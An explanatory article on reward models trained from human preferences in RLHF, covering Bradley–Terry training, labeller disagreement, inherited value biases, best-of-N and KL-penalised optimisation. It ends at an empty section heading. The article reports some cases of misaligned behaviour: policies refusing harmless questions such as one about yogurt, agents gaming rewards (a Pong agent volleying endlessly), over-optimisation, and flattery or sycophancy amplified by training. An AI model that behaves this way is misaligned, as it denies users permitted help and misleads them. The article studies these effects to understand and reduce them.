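# Reward models trained on human preferences: how they stand in for human judgement and what they reveal about a trained policy

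## What a reward model is and what it stands in for

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers train it on human comparisons. People read two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer, and the network learns to give the chosen answer the higher number. That number then becomes the reward in reinforcement learning, where a system tries out behaviour and shifts towards whatever brought more reward. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it to turn language models, which at first only continue text, into assistants that answer questions.

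Developers train reward models on human preferences because nobody can write down what makes an answer good. For example, someone might ask a language model, "The leaves on my basil are turning yellow, what's wrong with it?" and the model might produce two candidate answers. The confident answer is "You're overwatering it. Let the soil dry out for a few days and it will recover." The careful answer is "Probably too much water or too little. Push a finger into the soil: if it's soggy, leave it alone for a few days, and if it's dry, water it now." A program can count the words in each answer and check the spelling, but helpfulness also depends on whether the advice is right and whether this person can act on it, and the balance between such qualities changes from prompt to prompt. A language model trained only on word counts and spelling would soon produce correctly spelled answers of the ideal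 length that didn't help anyone.

The difficulty predates chatbots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. A simple formula over the robot's sensor readings will capture the task only roughly, and the robot will often satisfy the formula without doing what its owner wants. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from Lambert's course on RLHF, gives a purer case, in which two chatbots each wrote a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. There is no answer key for deciding which poem is better.

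People can still choose between the poems, and choosing is far easier than writing. Plenty of people who know nothing about basil could pick one of the two answers above. Choosing is also easier than grading. One person might give the careful answer eight out of ten and another six, and either might change the score tomorrow. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks.

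### Origins

In the 2017 work, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, with no language involved. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds per pair on average. A network learned to predict their choices, and the agents trained on the network's output.

Such agents needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for any person to score, so the researchers trained a network to do the scoring. With the network scoring the rest, people had to give feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Nobody had a good idea how to write a reward formula for a backflip, but a simulated robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which took the researchers under an hour.

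OpenAI researchers then applied the method to text, at first mainly to summaries. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended it to instructions of all sorts. The result was InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained with RLHF. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

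### From comparisons to a trained policy

RLHF usually starts with a language model that can already answer questions to some degree. For InstructGPT, labellers wrote sample answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. Researchers call a language model in this setting a policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers. Given the basil prompt, the policy might produce the confident answer three times in ten, the careful answer twice in ten, and one of many other answers the rest of the time. The policy that RLHF starts from is called the reference policy.

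The first step is to collect comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking four answers yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. Suppose a labeller compares the two basil answers and picks the confident one because it is short and gets to the point.

Next, the developers build the reward model by copying the starting model and replacing its last layer, which produces words, with one that produces a score. They then train the network on all the comparisons so that the gap between two answers' scores matches, as closely as possible, the odds that a labeller would choose one over the other. The rule that links the gap to the odds is called the Bradley–Terry model. If the trained network gives the confident answer 1.4 and the careful answer 0.6, only the gap of 0.8 is meaningful, because adding ten to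 every score would leave the odds unchanged.

Last, the developers train the policy using the reward model's scores. The policy writes answers to a new set of prompts, about 31,000 for InstructGPT. The reward model scores each answer, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. No human judges the answers during this step. The score is a proxy reward, a number that training increases in place of what people want.

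Developers add a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy, because training too hard on the score tends to produce poor answers that score highly, which researchers call over-optimisation. They measure the movement by the KL divergence. To calculate it, they take the answers the policy now gives, divide each answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference policy, and average the logarithms of those ratios. If the two basil answers were the only possible ones and the reference policy gave each half the time, the divergence would be zero for a policy that still did so, about 0.37 for one that gave the confident answer nine times in ten, and 0.69 for one that always gave it.

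Developers can also repeat the steps by having labellers compare answers from the newest policy and training a new reward model on those comparisons. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons, however, came from policies not yet trained with reinforcement learning.

### What people want, what scores well, what the policy learned

RLHF involves three things that are easy to confuse: what people want, what the reward model scores highly, and what the policy has learned to do.

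The basil's owner wants a living plant, but the labeller sees only two pieces of text, and the confident answer looks better. If the soil is bone dry, following that higher-scoring answer kills the plant. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this gap. Their labellers had not written the users' prompts and had to guess what the users meant. The team also had labellers put helpfulness first while producing the training data, then put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". The reward model therefore learned from rankings that did not match its makers' priorities. They described the outcome as alignment to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and did not claim alignment to human values in general.

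*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) derived approximate written criteria from a reward model trained on the preferences of people resembling ordinary ChatGPT users. The criteria favoured an "affirmative, confident tone" and placed high value on concrete, usable content "even if minor inaccuracies" came with it. The criteria derived from a reward model trained on the preferences of experts on OpenAI's policies put more weight on accuracy and on avoiding invented detail. The prompts and answers also differed between the two groups, so the difference in criteria can't be attributed to the people alone. It does show that there is no single "human preference" for a reward model to learn.

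*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes policies trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness scores. When harmlessness carried a heavy weight in the mixture, the policies refused to answer questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The reward model used in training gave these refusals a positive score, but another harmlessness model, which had played no part in training, gave them a negative one. That second model is also a stand-in for human judgement, but a question about yogurt is clearly safe to answer.

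The gap between what people want and what the reward model scores highly can also widen during training. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start. As the agent improved, it reached situations that the early clips had not covered, where the reward model captured only part of what mattered. In the table-tennis game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and they repeated the same volley endlessly.

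We could not tell what the policy has learned even from a complete list of the reward model's scores. A policy learns only from the answers it produces, so if it never produced an answer to the basil prompt that was both careful and brisk, it will not have learned to give one, however high the score would have been. It may also have learned something broader than the scores support. Suppose naming a single cause scored well for plants, recipes and broken printers, and the policy picked up a general habit of doing so. It would then give a single cause to a user who writes in about chest pain, although the reward model might score that answer far below the advice to call a doctor.

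Some habits don't come from the reward, since the reference policy may have favoured the confident answer from the start. Two policies that gave identical answers throughout training could also have produced them in different ways. One might simply have the habit, while the other predicts which answer is likely to score well and gives that one, which researchers call reward-seeking.

These distinctions matter because researchers use reward models in two ways. First, they treat the score as a measure of alignment, inferring from a higher average score that the policy is closer to what people want. That inference is only as good as the match between the scores and what people want. Second, they treat the reward model as evidence about the policy. If a policy has started to flatter its users, a researcher can check whether the reward model scores flattery highly. Sodhi and colleagues had this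 use in mind when they asked what behaviour OpenAI's reward models teach. Inferences from the reward model to the policy depend on the policy having learned what the scores favoured.

A reward model can be a poor stand-in for human judgement and still help explain a trained policy's behaviour. In the yogurt case, the harmlessness score was a bad measure of good behaviour because needless refusals raised it, but it was still a very good clue to why the policies refused.

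### Preference reward models among other rewards in 2026

Human preference is now one of several sources of reward. In mathematics and programming, software can compare an answer with a known solution or run tests on it, which gives what developers call verifiable rewards. For open-ended tasks, developers can also prompt a language model to judge answers against written criteria, called a rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual scheme, in which the judge assesses each criterion and the results are combined into one number. A rubric for the basil prompt might give one point for explaining how to tell overwatering from underwatering and another for keeping to four sentences.

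*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes verifiable rewards as reliable but limited to outcomes that software can check. Advice about basil, for example, has no test suite. The paper says preference reward models apply broadly but need preference data and can be opaque. Anyone can read a rubric, but the reward then depends heavily on the quality of the judge, and Sodhi and colleagues add that developers calibrate such judges against only a small set of human preferences.

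*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how an Amazon team combined these rewards to train an open model in eight stages. The model first learned to imitate sample answers. It then went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on mathematics, science and code. Next, a rubric-based judge scored how well it followed instructions, three stages taught it to use tools, and the final stage was RLHF. The team ordered the stages largely by how easily a policy could game the reward, meaning raise the score without doing the task better. They put RLHF last because they saw a real risk that the policy would game the preference reward, and they wanted to train on it only briefly.

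The last stage still raised the model's win rate in creative writing on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard v2, from 38.6% to 53.0%, though the public GLM-4.5-Air model, built on the same base, scored 60.3%. Chang and colleagues say that some of their conclusions rest on training experience rather than full ablations (experiments that change one ingredient at a time), so the ordering is best treated as an informed working rule.

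The chip maker NVIDIA follows a similar order. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes verifiable rewards as the primary stage of reinforcement learning and RLHF as a separate, later stage for instruction following, robustness and overall interaction quality. For the successor models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA used both kinds of training on the larger model but did not use RLHF on the smaller one.

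*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, no longer uses the conventional reward model that turns human comparisons into one number. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek has the policy itself evaluate answers against rubrics, and uses reinforcement learning to train it to judge and to answer at the same time. DeepSeek says this works better and needs only a minimal set of human annotations.

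Human comparisons can also train reward models other than the conventional network. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how NVIDIA took a language model that reasons in text and trained it to judge answers, using human preference data for much of the training. The paper cites several studies in which such generative reward models generalized better to new cases than Bradley–Terry models, which lowered the risk of the policy gaming the reward during RLHF.

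## Training a reward model from human comparisons

To collect comparisons for a conventional reward model, developers often sample answers from the policy they plan to train or from an earlier version of it. The record of each comparison contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but usually not the labeller's reasons or how close the decision was.

The reward model starts as a copy of a language model with a new last layer. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of numbers at each position. Its original last layer converts that list into a score for every token that could come next. The new layer, called a scalar head, converts the list into a single number. Developers feed in the prompt and the answer together and use the number at the last token, when the network has processed the whole text. The scalar head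 starts with arbitrary values, but the layers beneath it start with what the language model has already learned. The two answers in a comparison go through the same network separately, so the finished model can score an answer on its own.

Training then needs a measure of how badly the scores fit a labeller's choice, which researchers call a loss. The Bradley–Terry model supplies it. If r(chosen) and r(rejected) are the two scores, the model gives the labeller's choice the probability

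exp(r(chosen)) / (exp(r(chosen)) + exp(r(rejected))).

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(chosen)) leaves an expression that depends only on the gap between the scores. This is the sigmoid function, written σ, which turns a gap of zero into a probability of one half and approaches one as the gap grows. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

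Suppose that partway through training the network scores the confident basil answer 1.2 and the careful one 0.4, and the labeller chose the confident one. The gap is 0.8, so the network gives that choice a probability of 0.69 (the sigmoid of 0.8), and the loss is 0.37. Had the labeller chosen the careful answer, the probability of that choice would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. The training algorithm changes the network's parameters slightly to lower the average loss over a batch of pairs. How strongly a pair pushes its two scores apart equals one minus the probability the network gave to the labeller's choice, so choosing the careful answer would push more than twice as hard as choosing the confident one (0.69 against 0.31). Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding 5 to both would change neither the probability nor the loss.

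### What comparisons leave open

Labellers compare two answers to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own free constant. No comparison connects advice about basil with a poem about a goldfish, so a score of 1.2 for the advice and 0.9 for the poem doesn't establish that the advice is better. The free constant matters little in other uses of the Bradley–Terry model, such as chess, where players have all met each other directly or through a chain of opponents, so fixing one player's rating fixes everyone's. More generally, *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) states that one constraint is enough provided that the comparisons connect all the items.

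The constants aren't completely arbitrary in practice, because a single network has to score every prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives this as a reason the classical theory does not carry over directly. *ResponseRank* (2025) says scores are meaningfully comparable only where similar training comparisons link the answers.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much information the constants carry. The researchers used six open reward models and 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated four answers to each prompt for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They pooled all the answers and kept the 30% with the highest scores. The kept answers had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the reward model, against 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted from each score the average that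 the same model gave to twelve other answers to that prompt. This removes most of the prompt's constant without changing the order of its answers. The average rating of the kept answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

So the constants did carry information, even in the three models trained on pairwise comparisons, whose loss does not reward this. This is probably because flaws that lost comparisons under some prompts lower the score under all prompts, so every answer to a prompt that is hard to answer well gets a low score. Training for this information directly works better than getting it as a by-product. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on ratings, some to match both each prompt's average rating and the rating differences between its answers, and others to match only the differences. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models trained only on differences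 ordered slightly more pairs correctly within a prompt (76.1% against 75.3%), but the answers they selected across prompts had an average rating 0.12 points lower.

The size of a gap can be inferred more reliably than the constant, because labellers sometimes choose the worse option. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what could be learned from unlimited comparisons. If labellers always chose the better option, comparisons would reveal little more than the order. If they sometimes chose the worse one, and did so more often when the two were close, the rate of these choices would reveal how far apart the options were. A 69% majority for the confident answer means a gap of 0.8, and a 90% majority would mean a gap of 2.2. This only works if the errors follow the Bradley–Terry pattern,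 and Skalse and colleagues doubt that real human choices do so exactly. The sizes matter because two reward models that put every pair in the same order can still produce different policies, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

A more serious ambiguity is which feature of an answer the score responds to. If the more accurate answer was also the longer one in every pair the labellers judged, a reward model that scored length would fit the data as well as one that scored accuracy. The two would disagree only about an answer that was long and wrong. Lamparth and colleagues say that a feature irrelevant to quality can be impossible to distinguish from one that matters, and that a larger sample does not remove the problem. More varied pairs would help, since a single long, wrong answer that lost its comparison would count against the length model. Where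 the data don't distinguish between features, the learning algorithm's own tendencies determine which one the model scores.

Labellers' choices also depend on how carefully they read, not only on what they value. In the model set out in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), the log-odds of a choice equal the difference in value multiplied by the labeller's attention, plus a default leaning unrelated to value. A 69% majority for the confident basil answer corresponds to log-odds of 0.8. The labellers may have read with full attention and valued that answer 0.8 more. Or they may have given the task half their attention and leaned towards short answers by 1.3, even though on reflection they would value the careful answer 1.0 more, since 0.5 × (−1.0) + 1.3 is also 0.8. The paper proves that for any values, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly, so neither a larger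 network nor more comparisons of the same kind can identify the labellers' values. The proof allows a different default for every pair, which is a permissive assumption. But even with no defaults, if attention varied from pair to pair, the choices would not determine the sizes of the differences in value.

### When labellers disagree

Using many labellers adds a further problem, because the standard loss treats disagreement between people as if it were one person's inconsistency. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the disagreements in human preference datasets into ten categories. Most came from causes other than random error, such as unclear prompts or differences over style. For example, some gardeners want a brief instruction, while others want to understand their plant. The reward model's input doesn't include who is asking or who did the labelling, so each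 answer gets the same score for everyone.

That score is an unusual kind of average, because it counts each user's choice once, however much is at stake for that user. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Its developers ask users, most of whom are well off, whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of users would find other content more useful by 0.1 points, while the remaining 20% would find the grant information more useful by 10. Averaged over everyone, including the grant is better by 1.92 points. But the answer without the grant gets a score 1.39 higher, because 80% of users choose it.

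In the earlier account of labellers who make errors, a large gap meant that one answer was much better, whereas in the Pell Grant case it means only that many people preferred that answer. The comparisons look the same in both cases, so a developer who sees a gap of 1.39 can't tell whether one answer is much better or was just preferred by many people.

With more than two answers, averaging over labellers can give the top score to an answer even when most labellers prefer a different one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats the others in the pool. The proof assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a network free to assign any scores. For example, suppose the pool holds the two basil answers and a rambling third one. Of every 100 labellers, 60 rank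 the confident answer first, the careful one second and the rambling one last. The other 40 rank the careful answer first, the rambling one second and the confident one last. The confident answer beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average is 60%. The careful answer beats the confident one only 40% of the time but always beats the rambling one, so its average is 70% and it gets the top score.

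If the developers had never sampled the rambling answer, the other two would have ranked in the opposite order. The rule also gives labellers a reason to lie. If the 60 pretended to prefer the rambling answer to the careful one, the careful answer's average would drop to 40% and their favourite would win.

Developers can't reconstruct the groups afterwards from pairs alone. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, illustrate this with an old puzzle about buses. Passengers split evenly when choosing between a red bus and a blue one, and also when choosing between two companies' red buses. The many-option version of the Bradley–Terry model therefore predicts that each of the three buses gets a third of the passengers, so two thirds ride red. But the people who like blue still take the blue bus, and only half ride red. The even splits don't show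 that the two red buses appeal to the same people. For a standard model of correlated preferences, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that infinitely many patterns of correlation fit any set of pairwise results, and that asking people to choose the best of three options is enough to find the right pattern.

### Other designs

One response to these problems is to give the reward model several heads, each of which scores an attribute such as helpfulness. Three of the six models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested work this way, including ArmoRM, which can also combine its attribute scores into one number. These models learn from ratings of single answers. Unlike comparisons, ratings put answers to different prompts on the same scale, and separate attribute scores make it easier to see why an answer did well. However, people give ratings less consistently than comparisons, and someone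 has to decide how much each attribute counts.

A second change is to have the reward model output a range of possible scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such a model on an unlabelled mixture of comparisons, some judged on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. The spread of its scores showed where the two aims conflicted. Many jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a chatbot's refusals, set helpfulness against harmlessness. When the researchers penalised answers with widely spread scores, the reward model favoured jailbroken answers much less often.

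*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the ordinary Bradley–Terry model is a special case of this probabilistic approach. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that when a model outputs a mean and a spread, comparisons alone cannot determine both. Both can be determined once each answer also has two labels, which record whether its quality exceeds each of two fixed thresholds.

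Generative reward models depart further from the standard design. They keep the language model's output layer, read both answers together, write a critique and then give a verdict. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, with a reward of one when the verdict matches the human label and zero when it doesn't. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can earn this reward with a bad critique or by guessing, because there are only two possible verdicts on a pair. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where a wrong argument rarely leads to the right answer.

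Researchers compared critiques written by reward models with critiques people had written for the same pairs of answers. In most of the models tested, between 20% and 30% of correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, and in one small model it was 44%. In one example, about the causes of the French Revolution, a reward model called both answers factually correct and chose the better-structured one. The human critic had chosen the same answer because the other contained historical errors. The percentages depend on another language model's judgement of whether two critiques made the same main points, and a valid objection that the human critic had not thought of could count as a flaw. That language model agreed with the researchers' own labels about 92% of the time, but this was checked on only 49 examples.

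Wang and colleagues then added a bonus to the reward when the verdict was correct and the critique shared its main points with the human one. Models trained this way gave better verdicts and better critiques. Because human critiques are expensive, the researchers also trained another network to predict the bonus for pairs without a human critique. As the earlier finding showed, an explanation can be wrong even when the verdict is right, so a reward model's explanations may mislead anyone who reads them to learn what it favours.

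### How developers curate the comparisons

Better data can matter more than a new design. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes eight open reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The models use a plain scalar head and the Bradley–Terry loss, yet the strongest outscored the much larger generative reward models of the time on average across benchmarks. The researchers attribute this to their training data, 26 million pairs selected from a collection of 40 million.

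Almost all of the pairs came from more than 40 existing public sources, and many had labels produced by a language model. The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. During this stage, human annotators checked a small part of the collection under a strict protocol. A language model drafted notes for them on each pair, describing the type of task, how subjective and controversial it was, and what a good answer should contain. The annotators had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision.

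Language models labelled the rest of the first-stage data. For each new pair, the researchers put similar human-labelled pairs into the prompt as examples. They then trained a reward model on the machine-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-labelled ones. To focus the next round on the reward model's mistakes, they looked for up to eight new pairs similar to each human-labelled pair the model got wrong, and fewer for each one it predicted correctly and confidently.

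The second stage covered tens of millions of pairs and involved no human labelling. A pair could keep its existing label if the label matched the prediction of the best reward model from the first stage. Otherwise, language models judged the pair again. The researchers also trained a separate reward model only on human-verified pairs and filtered out labels that conflicted with its predictions.

Tests of this process suggest that the human effort was worthwhile. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model, while a reward model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large. In the first round, filtering by people raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 points for filtering by language models alone.

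How the annotators worked also made a large difference, and the best annotators gave judgements closer to researched verdicts than to first impressions. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers, as the basil labeller did, improved the score by 0.4 points. With the notes, they improved it by 1.1 points, and with the full protocol and its tools, by 3.2.

Liu and colleagues also tried reversing the labels of discarded pairs and adding them back in, which raised the scores again. Many of those labels were presumably mistakes. But filtering for consistency can't separate a mistake from a minority opinion, and if most disagreement is genuine, as Zhang and colleagues found, reversing labels will sometimes reverse a real preference. The second stage also leaves unreviewed any error that the reward model shares with the original labels.

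### What the base model contributes

The Skywork-Reward-V2 models start from two families of language models, Llama and Qwen. Where comparisons don't determine the reward, a reward model's scores depend partly on the language model it started from, called the base model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied this influence in ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They asked 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and compared the scores of two sets of words that psychologists use to study values. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

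The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever, so it is unlikely that each family simply favours certain words whatever the question. The researchers call the effect medium-sized. Among all possible one-token answers, the ten that the Gemma-based models scored highest included, on average, five communion words and no agency words. For the Llama-based models the averages were 3.67 and 2.33.

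Ten published models differ in their developers' data and methods as well as their base. Christian and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. First, they examined the language models themselves and found the same split in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma give to these words, both before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Second, they trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using the same comparisons, Bradley–Terry loss and settings for both. One pair of models learned from about 77,000 comparisons in an earlier Skywork dataset. Others learned from roughly 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons in a separate collection called Unified Feedback.

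In the Skywork runs, the difference between the two reward models was largest at the start. It narrowed during training as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words. The rankings stabilized about a third of the way through, with a gap remaining. Switching to the other dataset had little effect, but the amount of data mattered, and it took around 100,000 comparisons or more to mitigate the difference in these experiments.

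That figure is not a general threshold. A reward model built on Qwen favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and its difference from the Llama-based model persisted at the largest amount of data. Another team's Llama- and Gemma-based reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. However, their training objective included a term to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its leanings too.

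The trained models in these experiments were small, and most of the evidence comes from one-word answers to questions that real users seldom ask. Preference data probably contain few comparisons that bear on whether love is greater than freedom, so a base model's influence should be easiest to find on questions like this. The basil answers might show much less of it. The experiments measured scores, and a policy trained on those scores might pick up only part of the difference. But the experiments do show that two developers could use identical comparisons and settings and end up with reward models that favour different values.

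## Scoring a policy's answers and training on the score

How much a reward model's leanings affect a chatbot's users depends on how developers use its scores. They can use the scores to choose among answers the policy already writes, or to train the policy to write different ones.

### Choosing among samples

The simplest method is best-of-N. For each prompt, the system samples N answers from the policy, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. The policy doesn't change. Only the order of the scores matters, so the size of the gaps between them makes no difference, and neither does the prompt's free constant, which shifts all N scores equally. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says that the "Pro" tiers of chatbots, which use extra computing power on each query, often use related techniques.

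Developers can also use the scores to filter training data, a method called rejection sampling. They sample 10 to 30 or more answers to each prompt, score them and train the policy to imitate the best. They can keep the best answer to each prompt or the best answers overall. In Lambert's example, which has four answers to each of five prompts, keeping the five best of all twenty yields two answers to one prompt and none to another. Choosing the best overall means comparing scores across prompts, so the result depends partly on constants that pairwise comparisons don't determine. Lambert's companion exercises include training a copy of the policy on randomly picked answers as a control. If the policy trained on high-scoring answers does no better than this copy, the scores aren't helping.

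Best-of-N shifts the distribution of answers that users see, and the KL divergence measures by how much. Suppose that no two answers have the same score and that each is so improbable that the policy almost never writes it twice. Take an answer that outscores a fraction u of the policy's answers. For the system to return it, the other N − 1 samples must all score lower, so best-of-N makes it N × u^(N−1) times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the returned answers gives the divergence:

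log N − (N − 1)/N.

For N = 16 this is 2.773 − 0.9375, or about 1.84 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural). The divergence grows slowly with N, reaching only about 10 nats at 60,000 samples, the most that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula gives an upper limit on the divergence. Many papers had treated it as exact. Suppose the two basil answers were the only possible ones and the policy gave each half the time. Best-of-16 would return the higher-scoring answer unless all 16 samples were the other one, which has a 1 in 65,536 chance of happening. The true divergence is then 0.69 nats, and no larger N can raise it above that. For long answers, which rarely repeat word for word, the formula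 is close to the true value.

Beirami and colleagues also showed that best-of-N beats a single fresh answer from the same policy at most N/(N + 1) of the time when the reward model used for selection scores both answers. For N = 16 the limit is 94%, because the fresh answer is in effect a seventeenth sample and has a one in 17 chance of scoring highest.

### The RLHF objective

Best-of-N has to write N answers for each one it returns. Reinforcement learning moves that cost into training by changing the policy itself. The aim is to find the policy that maximises

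average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy),

where x is a prompt, y is one of the policy's answers to it and r is the reward model's score. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away from the reference policy, in points of score per nat.

The confident basil answer scored 1.4 and the careful one 0.6. With β set to 0.5, a policy that keeps giving each answer half the time has an average score of 1.00 and no penalty. A policy that always gives the confident answer scores 1.40, but the penalty for its divergence is 0.5 × 0.69, which leaves 1.05. The best policy gives the confident answer 83% of the time and has a total of 1.15 after the penalty.

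There is an exact formula for this optimum, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π*(y|x) is the probability under the best policy. The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β), then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the new probabilities add up to one. For the basil answers, the gap of 0.8 divided by 0.5 is 1.6, and exp(1.6) is about 5, so even odds between the two become about five to one, or 83%, in favour of the higher-scoring answer.

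*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a short proof that π* achieves a higher objective than any other policy. For any policy, the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between that policy and π*. β log Z(x) doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero if the policy matches π* and positive otherwise.

In the formula, adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the policy, because Z(x) absorbs it. Two answers with the same score keep their relative probabilities, so in theory a policy that wrote many equally good poems will go on writing all of them. An answer that the reference policy never gives keeps a probability of zero.

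### How small quirks grow

The exponential in the formula can make a feature dominate the trained policy's answers even when labellers prefer it only slightly. Suppose that 1% of the reference policy's answers end with a line such as "You've got this!", and that the reward model scores these answers 0.5 higher than equally good answers without it. In the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.5 means a labeller would choose the answer with the line 62% of the time. Someone reading a few dozen comparisons could easily miss a preference that weak.

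At β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the odds of the line appearing by exp(0.5/0.5), or 2.7. The odds start at 1 to 99, so the line's share of answers rises from 1% to 2.7%. With the same reward model but β = 0.1, the multiplier is exp(0.5/0.1), or 148, and the share rises from 1% to 60%.

Suppose the reward model's scores were all twice as large. Every pair of answers would stay in the same order, so the model's accuracy on human comparisons would be unchanged and best-of-N would return the same answers. But the bonus for the line would be 1.0, and at β = 0.1 the line's share would rise to 99.6%. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, multiplying the scores by a number has the same effect as dividing β by it. We therefore can't tell much from β about how strongly training favours higher-scoring answers unless we also know the scale of the scores, which depends partly on how much the labellers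 agreed.

Best-of-N limits how far a rare feature can spread. Even if every answer with the line outscored every answer without it, best-of-16 could return an answer with the line only when at least one of the 16 samples contained it, which happens 15% of the time. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, yet the shift from 1% to 60% has a KL divergence of only 2.1 nats, little more than the 1.84 for best-of-16. Gao and colleagues point out more generally that a small but well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially at a low divergence. A low KL divergence is therefore weak evidence that no particular habit has spread.

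Penalising the divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference policy to the trained one, would not solve the problem. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the optimum for that penalty and shows that the highest-scoring kind of answer still dominates once its advantage is large enough relative to β. If we apply its formula to the example, the line's share rises to 10% at β = 0.5 and 80% at β = 0.1, more than under the usual penalty.

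In real data, answers with a given feature also differ from the rest in other ways. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the exact condition under which the optimum makes a feature more common. The paper studies sycophancy, here meaning the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief, but the result holds for any feature. Among the reference policy's answers to a prompt, the average of exp(r/β) must be higher for those with the feature than for those without it. When β is large, this amounts to comparing the average scores of the two groups.

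When β is small, the highest scores count for much more, which can change whether training makes a kind of answer more or less common. Suppose that answers without flattery all score 0. Of the flattering answers, 95% score −0.2 because the flattery is clumsy, and 5% score 1.0 because it is skilful. The average score for flattery is −0.14, and at β = 1 training makes it rarer. At β = 0.1, the skilful 5% get a multiplier of about 22,000, and training makes flattery much more common. A researcher who compared only the average scores would wrongly predict that it becomes rarer. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar condition for best-of-N, with the multiplier based on an answer's rank instead of its score.

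The size of the shift also depends on how often the feature appears in the reference policy's answers. If those answers almost never agree with false beliefs, training has little to amplify.

### How PPO and GRPO approach the optimum

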